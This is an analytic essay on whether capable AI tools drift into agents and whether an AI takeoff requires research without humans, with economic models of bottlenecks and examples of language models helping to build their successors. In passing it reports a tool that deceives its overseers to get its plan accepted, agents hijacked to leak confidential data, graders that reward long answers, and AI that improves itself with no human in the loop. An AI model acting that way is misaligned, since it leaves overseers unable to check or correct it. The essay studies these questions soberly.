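*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, argues that for almost any goal, a capable tool's best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This is because the best plan makes good use of every available resource, including the AI. Commenters objected that a request for directions to one town doesn't produce a route to another, and that a task with a clear end gives little reason to create something that never stops. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't rule out a bad suggestion. Somebody still has to accept the suggestion, so unless the tool deceives them, the outcome depends on what people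 choose when acting for themselves would be slower or give worse results.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that two pressures will lead the people who build and buy AI to choose agents. One is economic, because a person in the loop is slow and costly.

The reasoning uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, a faster machine can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system limits it to twice its present speed. The pressure to remove the person also grows as the machine improves. If a person and a machine each take five minutes, removing the person makes the process twice as fast. Once the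 machine needs only 30 seconds, removing the person makes it 11 times as fast.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The players' contribution shrank to preparing openings.

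The other part of the economic premise is that customers want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

This premise is strong where speed decides who wins and the machine's judgement is at least as good as the person's. Chess meets the second condition unusually well because the rules fix the goal and every game has a clear result. In much other work, part of the person's job is to decide what counts as a good result. A five-minute delay also does little harm in such work compared with a payment to the wrong account.

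Drexler distinguishes between participation, guidance and monitoring. A person who participates performs a step inside the process and may hold it up. A person who guides the process sets objectives and assesses results, while one who monitors it watches for trouble and can intervene. Neither has to delay each step. Drexler applies this distinction to basic AI research and expects many applications to need more human involvement. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong argument against having people approve every action, but a much weaker one against having them decide what the system is for.

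### Whether choosing makes a system more intelligent

Gwern relies more on the learning premise, that systems that make choices will also be better at answering questions. The argument for it starts with a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to talking. This is true of the best possible systems, but developers have limited data and computing time. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

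The stronger support comes from examples of choices that improve learning. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute. A training program can choose which examples to use next, and an automated search can choose the network's design. A system can also choose experiments to run in the physical world.

A program that chooses its own data can need far fewer examples. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. If it tests random temperatures, it will need roughly 1,000 tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten are enough, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, for simple problems like this one, choosing the data can reduce the number of examples needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the error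 the user will tolerate.

Gwern's best-known case is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, because this let it explore positions absent from the human games. Programs that learn only from human games can also struggle against strategies so bad that no experienced player would use them, since the data contain no replies to them.

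These examples use the word "action" very broadly. A network that concentrates on part of a sentence doesn't affect the outside world, and Karnofsky's tool could do the same while computing its answer. AlphaGo's self-play took place in simulated games during training, and the finished network could simply display a good move to a human player. A system trained with reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to be deployed as an agent. Drexler makes the related point that learning and competence are separable, since a learning algorithm can produce a system that doesn't contain that algorithm.

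The premise is much stronger for skills that consist of acting. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system couldn't learn the skill from it. The arm has to try its best sequence of movements, see what happens and try a better one. Long software projects are probably similar, because a model that never acts gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

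Gwern also doubts that Google Maps was ever a pure tool. Google presumably tests changes on its users and keeps the ones that increase use. Drivers who follow the directions also change the traffic that the program then measures. On this view, the software and the company together form an agent that pursues usage and advertising revenue. This is a good reason not to judge a system by its interface alone, although people at Google still decide what the tests should reward.

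### General ability without a general agent

Comprehensive AI services, Drexler's alternative to a single AGI agent, would spread general ability over many bounded services. In his example, a translation system takes in a text, outputs a translation and is finished. It might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering to translate well, but that knowledge doesn't require it to have plans for the world. The collection becomes general because one of its services is to develop new ones. Someone describes a need, and development systems interpret the request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, build it and test it.

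Drexler's account of self-improvement follows from this. Tasks in AI research are human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate these too. The improved technology then speeds up the next round of research, and the process never needs a machine that rewrites itself. Drexler thinks such a machine would be harder to build and would add little. This is a direct argument against the claim that self-improvement cannot begin until there is an independent AGI. The account still allows for agents, because some of the services would be agents with bounded tasks.

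The parts have turned out less specialised than Drexler's examples suggest. A single language model can translate, write software and discuss a contract. His separation of development from use has held up better, since companies generally train a model centrally and then keep its weights fixed when they provide it to users.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a more radical separation with "Scientist AI". It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. In standard notation, the answer to a question would be

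P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data), summed over the theories.

One suggested use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm. Suppose a theory with a 70% probability of being correct implies a 1% chance of harm, while a rival theory with a 30% probability implies a 40% chance. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 12.7%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would block the action, even though the more likely theory implies a risk below that limit.

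Bengio and colleagues also respond to part of the learning premise, arguing that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, without a reinforcement-learning agent. For instance, if two theories predict different results from the same test, that test is worth running. The system can output the design, and people can decide whether to carry it out. This keeps much of the benefit of choosing data but doesn't remove the delay.

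An election forecast might influence the election. To prevent this kind of effect, the system could make its predictions as if it didn't exist. Bengio and colleagues also expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its training objective has a single correct solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. That depends on training methods that get close enough to the solution with finite resources, and their paper is a research plan, not a report on a working system. They acknowledge that many of the tasks people perform would require agency. A Scientist AI could advise on a long software project or supervise the agent doing it, but it couldn't replace the agent.

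### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Others think developers should stop short of full autonomy even if it works. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people increase with the control that users hand over. Language models produce plausible errors. In a chat, a person has a chance to catch each error, but an agent may base its next step on it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and nobody corrects the mistakes, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. An outsider may also hijack an agent and make it send out confidential information, which can expose more people to attack.

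Mitchell and colleagues recommend semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control. They accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful, but they compare benefits and risks only qualitatively, so their comparison can't establish how much usefulness is worth giving up for a given restriction. They also define full autonomy in two ways. In their table of levels, a fully autonomous agent is one that creates and runs new code, which would include an ordinary coding agent that waits for its user's approval. Elsewhere they restrict the term to systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints", which is the more useful test. July's attack on Hugging Face showed that such constraints can fail.

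Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objects specifically to AI that improves itself without people. In the Associated Press report that Fortune carried in September 2026, he called this probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". He is alarmed partly because AI works much faster than people, so the process speeds up as AI does more of it. He thinks companies are getting closer to full autonomy in this work, and he is extremely scared of what will likely happen if they succeed.

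Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, defends human control on different grounds. She reserves the word "agent" for beings that act with forethought and intention and can reflect on themselves, which she says machines currently can't do. She argues that treating AI as an agent takes attention away from human purposes and from the people who design and control the machines. Her distinction matters for responsibility, but it doesn't determine what the software can do, since a program without intentions can still delete a database.

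### What happened to language models

Early language models came close to being tools, though no one had designed them to be safe. They predicted text, and people decided what to do with it. They didn't fit Karnofsky's description exactly, because they offered no list of scored options to inspect. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate an agent after training only on prediction. Much of the text it learned from came from people pursuing goals, so predicting what such a person would write next could mean writing a plan. Software built around the model could then carry out the plan.

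Developers have since moved in the direction that Gwern expected. By early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also took models beyond imitating human answers, as the learning premise implies. The choice of data also mattered, but a model doesn't have to make that choice. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, filtered the problems themselves.

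The history of language models gives less support to the claim that tools will be less intelligent than agents. Language models acquired their breadth by predicting text that people had collected, and reinforcement learning and harnesses built on what they had learned. Gwern could count these models' attention mechanism as support for the claim, since the essay lists attention among the useful kinds of action. But that would make every language model an agent whenever it processes a sentence, which removes the distinction between agents and Karnofsky's tools.

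People also remain in charge of much of the work. According to Fortune, Anthropic reports that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Claude doesn't lead the rest, even though Anthropic has both the expertise and the motive to hand it over.

Gwern didn't say when people would drop out, so this doesn't refute the economic premise. Advanced chess also went through a period when people and programs did best together. AI work may not follow the same course, because someone will still have to decide what to build and what risks to accept, however skilful the models become.

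### Impossible, outcompeted or chosen at a price

The claim that highly capable tools are impossible is hard to defend, because a language model that answers one question and stops is already useful across a wide range of subjects. As Yudkowsky's reply suggests, a much stronger system might search for answers in ways that resemble an agent's planning, so developers would have to check that it was only a tool. This is a reason for caution about future systems, but it doesn't prove that such a tool is impossible.

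The prediction that agents will outcompete tools depends on how buyers and rivals behave. It already looks right for tasks with many steps and results that a computer can check. It is weaker where the customer wants advice, or where the law requires someone to answer for the decision. People also set limits on competition. When a commenter on Karnofsky's objection argued that humanity always builds what it can imagine, another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb. The second commenter conceded that an agent might be harder to prevent, because with powerful enough computers, building one would require only knowing how.

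The evidence fits better with the view that a highly capable system can remain a tool if people choose to spend time supervising it. How much time this adds depends on the task. It adds almost none for a medical question that a doctor will review anyway. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions, a person who spends 30 seconds approving each one needs more than eight hours. If only ten of the actions could do serious harm, approving just those takes five minutes, but someone has to identify them first.

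## Whether a takeoff requires research without people

Supervision may slow AI research more than other work, because a delay to one model can also delay the next. If people spend an extra month checking a new model, the model after it may also arrive a month late. A takeoff is a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI does the research. If people delay every round of that research, perhaps a takeoff can't start until they leave. But it also depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, and that effect can be strong or weak whether or not people are involved.

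### Senses and levels of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in the strict sense that AISI describes as common, is the full automation of AI research and development, with no need for human intervention. In the broad sense, it is any loop in which better AI speeds up work on the next AI, and such loops began years ago. Leading AI companies are split between the two senses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, lists Karpathy and Patel among those who use the broad sense. It also notes a third use, in which the feedback must be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. People who agree about what is happening in a laboratory can therefore still disagree about whether RSI has started there.

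The strict sense is about who does the work, and the third is about speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term for this reason and defines four separate concepts. The last column of the table below adds what each definition implies for people.

| Term | Meaning | Can people still be involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today becomes an input to it tomorrow | Yes |
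| R&D automatability | AI can make technical improvements by itself that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost | Yes, for instance because of regulation or slow adoption |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to make progress speed up, with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs | Yes, if their number doesn't have to grow |
| Intelligence explosion | Capabilities go to infinity in a finite time | Yes, in the mathematics, if people never become a strict limit |

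*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint that 35 researchers in China posted in September 2026, divides self-improvement into five levels (The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026)). People lead development at the lower levels, and systems at higher levels become better at finding their own weaknesses (Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*). At the top level, a system improves the process of improvement itself.

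A single ladder combines what a system improves with who checks the result, but Chen and colleagues separate them. The system may improve its answers, its weights, the evaluator that judges it, or the research process. A person may review every change, an automatic test may judge the changes while people audit the outcome and control deployment, or the system may generate, check and apply changes with no human review. In nearly all of the papers they survey, people audit the outcome. Most of the papers also concern "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. This can happen without people in the loop. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the standard or the mechanism that improves it.

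In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), for example, Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote programs for a simulated robot that had to stack three bowls. After each round it received test results and revised its program. In one of three runs, the program's successes on hidden test layouts rose from 31 to 43 out of 45 over six rounds. Revised programs succeeded on about ten more layouts per round, on average, than programs rewritten from scratch. Most of that advantage came from keeping the previous version, though three runs are too few for statistical significance. None of the three programs passed the final exam, which allowed no safety failures. Claude itself was no better at writing the next program, because nothing in the loop changed the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general condition that the improvements from one cycle have to add to the capacity for further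 improvement.

### How much the remaining human work slows everything down

Suppose AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest as it was. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

This is the full form of Amdahl's law, which Gwern used for the share-trading system. With *a* = 0.8 and *s* = 10, the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. However fast the AI part becomes, the remaining fifth limits the speed-up to 5.

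The calculation depends on what people do with the time they save. Suppose a team of ten has a ten-week project with 80 person-weeks of programming and 20 of planning, and AI reduces the programming to 8. If only two members of the team can plan, they still need ten weeks, so the project finishes no sooner. If everyone can do both jobs, the team shares the remaining 28 person-weeks and finishes in 2.8 weeks, which is the speed-up of 3.6. The formula therefore holds only if people move to the work that AI can't do.

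It doesn't allow for a change in the mix of work. A researcher who can't tell which of ten ideas is best might have AI try all ten, which replaces some judgement with extra programming and computing time. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. For a team that divides its time in the best way, the standard formula gives

speed-up = ((1 − a) + a × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)),

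or simply s^a when σ is exactly 1. Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0. With the same *a* = 0.8, the results are very different:

| How easily AI-assisted work replaces the rest | σ | Speed-up when s = 10 | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 3.6 | 5 |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 4.9 | 25 |
| Moderately well | 1 | 6.3 | No limit |
| Easily | 2 | 8.2 | No limit |

This also gives a way to estimate the speed-up from how much code people produce. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, roughly the increase that Anthropic has reported. This increase would be impossible with no substitution, because a team that needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and gets no faster at the other work, can at most double its output of both. With σ = 1, the researchers' overall output has grown by a factor of 8^0.5, or about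 2.8. The estimate is similar if σ is 0.5 (2.7) or 2 (2.9), because when substitution is harder, coding must have sped up more to produce the same amount of code, and that leaves people more time for other work.

The estimate's weak point is its measure of code. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase is fourfold and the estimate drops to 2. It drops further if people now write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write before. More output per researcher also doesn't necessarily speed up AI progress by the same amount, because research needs chips too. But a large increase in code is still hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the bottleneck argument.

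Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. They were responding to comments by Karpathy, the mathematician Terence Tao and others that AI can already contribute to frontier research autonomously but picks only the low-hanging fruit. The robot needs no help with the apples it can reach, so it is autonomous in that part of the work. People still have to pick the rest, and once the low branches are bare, they need a robot with a longer reach rather than a faster one. In the formula, a longer reach means a larger *a*. If *a* rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the ceiling rises from 5 to 20.

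### When each improvement speeds up the next

A team that becomes 3.6 times faster and stays that way has had a single speed-up. In a self-reinforcing takeoff, the extra research has to produce AI that makes research faster still, even though good ideas may be getting harder to find.

A simple model shows how these forces compare. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much developers can get out of a given amount of computing power. Let *C* be all the research effort spent so far, and suppose that

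A = C^r.

Each doubling of cumulative effort then multiplies *A* by 2^r. That is 2.3 if *r* is 1.2, and 1.6 if *r* is 0.7.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that effort per month grows in proportion to *A*. Each time *A* doubles, the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

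times as long as the one before. For *r* = 1.2 this is 0.89, so progress keeps accelerating. For *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35, and progress slows down even though nobody is holding it up.

If people still limit the work, effort may grow more slowly than *A*. If it grows as *A*^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, doubling *A* multiplies the pace of effort by only 2^θ, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − θ) times as long as the last. Doublings therefore get shorter when rθ > 1.

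| | r | θ | rθ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| AI does all the research | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 54 years |
| People limit it | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 16 years |
| People limit it | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take ten years. Progress accelerates slightly more in the last row, which has people in the loop, than in the first, which doesn't. In the second row, full automation leads to stagnation. In this model, who does the research matters only through θ, and a high enough *r* can make up for a low θ.

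The model assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed, *r* stays constant, and each improvement is immediately available for research. It also assumes that two AI researchers working in parallel contribute as much as one working twice as long, and that better software leads to proportionally more research, rather than only improving other work such as customer service.

When people do part of the research, the most doubtful assumption is that θ stays constant. If human work is a strict bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law, θ equals the share of total time that the AI part still takes, which shrinks as AI gets faster. If *a* is again 0.8, *s* grows in step with *A*, and *r* is 2, progress accelerates only while θ is above a half. θ starts at 0.8, so progress accelerates at first. The acceleration ends when AI has become four times as fast, because its part of the work then takes as long as the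 human part and θ has fallen to a half. Research effort then runs at 2.5 times its original rate, but each doubling of *A* takes twice as much effort as at first, so doublings come only 1.25 times as fast. With *r* = 1.2, θ would have to exceed 0.83, so progress would never accelerate. People can prolong any acceleration by handing over more tasks as AI improves.

Cunningham and colleagues write the same condition as the sum of two loops. In the first, better algorithms affect how hard it is to find the next ones, and in the second, they raise AI capabilities, which help with the search. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the rate of improvement by more than 1% through the two loops combined. In the simple model, the first loop contributes 1 − 1/r and the second contributes θ, and their sum exceeds 1 exactly when rθ does.

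### Where people fit into the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemics. An infection spreads when each case causes more than one new case, and an improvement in AI research amplifies itself when its "reproduction number" is above 1:

R = (potential gain × share that gets through) / hardening.

The potential gain is how much a small increase in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of this gain is realized, because some results fail evaluation or never reach the next model. Hardening is how quickly further progress becomes harder. With capability measured on a logarithmic scale, the realized gain is θ and the hardening is 1/r, so R is rθ again.

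The share that gets through doesn't measure autonomy. Burtsev points out that it can be high with many people involved, if they evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous system whose results don't hold up. Suppose the potential gain is 1 and *r* is 1.2. If 70% gets through, R is 0.84 and each improvement has less effect than the last. At 90%, R is 1.08 and improvements amplify one another. A company with a backlog of unread results might get from 70% to 90%, and so start the acceleration, by hiring more reviewers.

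People also affect the delay between an improvement and the better model it produces. This delay doesn't change whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast gains can grow. Burtsev finds that the growth rate of a small gain can't exceed (ln R)/delay, however much research goes on. With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, a gain takes at least 23 months to double. With a delay of one month, it could double in just under four. Slow human review lengthens the delay, but so do training runs and safety tests.

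Burtsev's framework also covers several organisations that learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 for their own improvements and 0.4 for improvements from the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Improvements move between laboratories through publications, shared software and researchers who change jobs, so a feedback loop for the whole industry can run partly through people.

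Rapid progress alone does not show that R has passed 1. More money, staff and chips can speed up progress without any amplification, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may look ordinary for some time. Amplification can also end when progress becomes too hard. These results describe small changes within a simplified model, and Burtsev presents the numerical scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts.

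### What is known about *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers need to know how much software has improved and how much effort that took. As one measure of the improvement, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2's score at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means it halved about every nine months.

The effort is harder to count. If cumulative research effort grew 100-fold over the same period, *r* would be about 1.4, high enough for fully automated research to accelerate. If it grew 1,000-fold, *r* would be 0.95, which is too low. The answer could depend on whether effort includes the computing power used for experiments or only researchers' hours. The AI companies' stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive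 growth*, and staff numbers have presumably grown more slowly. The 700-fold figure also concerns a single, fairly easy target, and gains at the frontier may have been larger or smaller.

Evidence from other technologies doesn't settle the matter. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1% rise in the level of technology increases the rate of improvement by much less than 1%, so steady growth has required more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms, by Erdil and colleagues and by Eth and Davidson, also conclude that progress would not sustain its own acceleration without additional feedback loops. But in the simple model, a 1% rise in technology changes the rate of improvement by (1 − 1/*r*)%, which is less than 1% for every positive value of *r*. The figure is 0.17% when *r* is 1.2 and −0.43% when *r* is 0.7. The historical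 evidence makes it unlikely that software would take off with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, but whether it would take off with automated research depends on whether this figure is above or below zero.

### Whether chips would hold back an automated laboratory

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI companies often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments. If better researchers can't replace experiments, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips will soon have more ideas than it can test, whether those ideas come from people or from AI.

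The same mathematics applies with computing power in place of people. Suppose research effort is thinking^0.55 × computing power^0.45. This formula is illustrative and assumes the two can replace each other moderately well. With the number of chips fixed, θ is 0.55 even if AI does all the thinking, so acceleration requires *r* above 1.8. If research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, θ falls towards zero and the acceleration ends whatever the value of *r*. If thinking can replace experiments well, θ can stay close to 1.

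Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, have studied this question separately, as have Ho and Whitfill. The case for a serious bottleneck is that algorithmic progress has historically accompanied growth in computing power, so nobody has seen how it would fare without that growth. An idea that works in a small model may also fail in a large one, and only a large experiment can reveal this. The case against is that a project needs fewer experiments if they are chosen well. In the example of finding a material's breaking temperature, choosing each test well reduced 1,000 tests to ten. AI can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as better algorithms have done for training. How large these savings would be at the frontier is an empirical question, and past data are a poor guide because the numbers of chips and researchers increased together.

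Cunningham and colleagues also discuss possible shortages of high-quality data and of computing power, both for running the AI researchers and for training the next model. Ho and colleagues, however, argue that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data. If so, data would not become a bottleneck. A larger economic loop, in which AI earns money to buy more chips and data, could relieve some of the shortages. It is slower than a software loop because it depends on investors, power supplies and customers.

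These limits would restrict a fully autonomous laboratory as much as one with a human staff, and possibly more, because it would use up its experiments faster. They therefore give no reason to think that a takeoff requires research without people. But they weaken Good's argument that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines.

### How strong the loop is now

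Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. By their calibration, this requires each extra point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15%. They estimate from AI engineers' reported gains that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of about 2.4 at 9% per point and about 4 at 15%.

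By this estimate, the feedback is about three-fifths as strong as a self-sustaining acceleration would require. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that such an acceleration is probably not under way, but they also find that the return on each point has been rising. The calculation is rough, as they acknowledge, because it depends on engineers' reported gains and on an index whose points may not always represent equal steps. If the 9% were really 12%, or the threshold were 12%, the gap would halve.

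The measured 9% comes from companies where people direct the research, and the threshold doesn't depend on how many people are involved. Gains from a better assistant that people still supervise would count towards the missing six percentage points just as much as gains from an agent that worked alone. Full automation might raise the figure a lot, particularly if human judgement is holding it down, but other improvements could raise it too.

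METR's note about the paper, by two of its co-authors, is more cautious and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list reasons why an acceleration might fizzle, including shortages of data and chips, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Their conclusion reflects weak evidence on both sides, and METR reviews such notes less than its research posts.

AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing figures on their own research. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the companies have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Cunningham and colleagues ask for similar figures, along with the rate at which algorithms improve inside the companies and the division of research spending between people, data, experiments and running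 AI. Without those numbers, outsiders have to infer the strength of the feedback loop from engineers' impressions and published benchmarks.

A real acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become steadily better at tuning algorithms, which would speed up further tuning, while improving much more slowly at medicine or law. The loop would sustain itself, but most people would notice little change. Conversely, a model might improve at many economically useful tasks without getting better at the skills AI research requires.

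### A takeoff made of people and agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next explosion to involve billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy.

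They also point to reasoning models, which seem to work through problems partly by simulating a debate between different points of view. In their earlier experiments, encouraging this kind of internal conversation made models more accurate. From this they conclude that better AI will come more from richer groups of minds, including people, than from one enormous model.

This is a good argument that a takeoff could differ in shape from the one Good described, but it doesn't establish how quickly progress would accelerate or whether it would sustain itself. Evans and colleagues write that the explosion is "already here", which is true only in a much looser sense than the one Cunningham and colleagues define. Evans and colleagues' case for keeping people in the loop is also partly political. They want people and AI systems to check one another, as branches of government do, and people could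 choose that arrangement even if an all-machine laboratory were faster. Burtsev's calculation for connected laboratories gives their view some support, because a group can amplify improvements that none of its members could amplify alone.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by contrast, keeps to the strict sense. It argues that improving parts of AI under human direction is radically different from building a system that keeps improving with only power, chips and data. It draws a comparison with biologists, who in seventy years have made many components of living things but have not created self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals. The essay also predicts that major new ideas in AI will keep coming from people for the foreseeable future.

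The comparison is a fair warning that progress on the parts doesn't add up to a working whole. It is less relevant to acceleration, because an unfinished AI researcher can already write code for the next version, while a half-finished cell doesn't help biologists complete it. If people keep supplying the major ideas and AI does the rest faster and faster, the strict loop may never close, but research could still become several times faster. The size of the speedup depends on how often progress has to wait for a major idea.

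### What full autonomy would add

Research can speed up greatly while people still do part of it. If the tasks that AI can't help with took 5% of the time before AI, research could become up to 20 times as fast, even with no substitution between tasks. At that pace, a year's progress would take about 18 days. Acceleration can also feed on itself with people still involved, provided that rθ is above 1. Either case would count as a takeoff under most ordinary uses of the word.

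Gwern's argument implies that keeping people involved slows research proportionally more the longer the acceleration continues. If human decisions take two weeks of a 26-week round of research, they account for about 8% of the time. Once AI has reduced the other 24 weeks to two, they account for half. People could then decide about several rounds at once, rely on automatic tests for routine choices, or review results while the next round is already running. Each of these gives AI more freedom within a round but leaves people some control over the direction. If people do none of them, human decisions become a bottleneck and the acceleration ends.

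For an acceleration to continue through many more rounds, the time each round spends waiting for people therefore has to keep falling, eventually to almost nothing. AI would have to be able to do nearly all of the research, but it would not have to choose its own goals. People could still watch the work, change its aims or stop it, as long as research didn't pause for them in the meantime. On Feng and colleagues' scale, they would be observers.

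A self-improvement loop requires full autonomy by definition only if it continues without people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement, according to the Hindustan Times. If this happens, the pace of progress might change very little at that point, because people may already be doing only a small share of the work, and a laboratory that is short of chips will still have to wait for its experiments.

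## What language models do in AI development

A takeoff can happen with people still involved, as long as AI does a growing share of the research, so it matters a lot how large that share already is. By late 2026, language models were contributing to every stage of building their successors. They help most with clearly specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and least with deciding what to try.

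### Choosing data and grading answers

A language model can choose training text. To build FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset released in 2024, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Using a large model to rate every page in the collection would have cost too much, so Hugging Face used these ratings to train a much smaller model that could rate the rest. Keeping only the pages that scored at least 3 reduced the collection from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. People wrote the instructions on what counts as educational and chose the cut-off.

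Models also write training data, as they did for Olmo 3, and some methods use one model both to write examples and to grade answers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares two answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use many of these choices to train another model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. People still wrote the principles and provided the helpfulness ratings used in training.

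A grader like this is useful where no test suite or proof checker can judge the result, but bad answers can pass it more easily. If it gives slightly higher scores to long answers, for example, training will produce a long-winded model, and someone has to notice the problem.

### Writing training code and programs for chips

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, used language models to speed up the training of language models. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then puts some of the best versions so far into a prompt for one of Google's Gemini models, which suggests an edit. The evaluator scores the edited program, and promising versions go into later prompts.

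One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that controls how a chip carries out a particular calculation. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers, which it has to split into blocks that suit the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the blocks that made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 23% increase in speed saves about 19% of the kernel's running time, so the kernel must have accounted for roughly a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

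Google made these measurements itself, but time and chips saved are better evidence than a count of lines of code written. The measurements also describe a feedback loop, because Gemini models shortened the training of Gemini models. The loop was weak, since a model that trains 1% faster adds very little to the next round of research. People also chose the problems and wrote the evaluators.

Most of the code that models write for AI companies is more ordinary. OpenAI researchers say coding agents have cut the time needed to build some experimental tools from several days to one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

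### Running experiments and coming up with ideas

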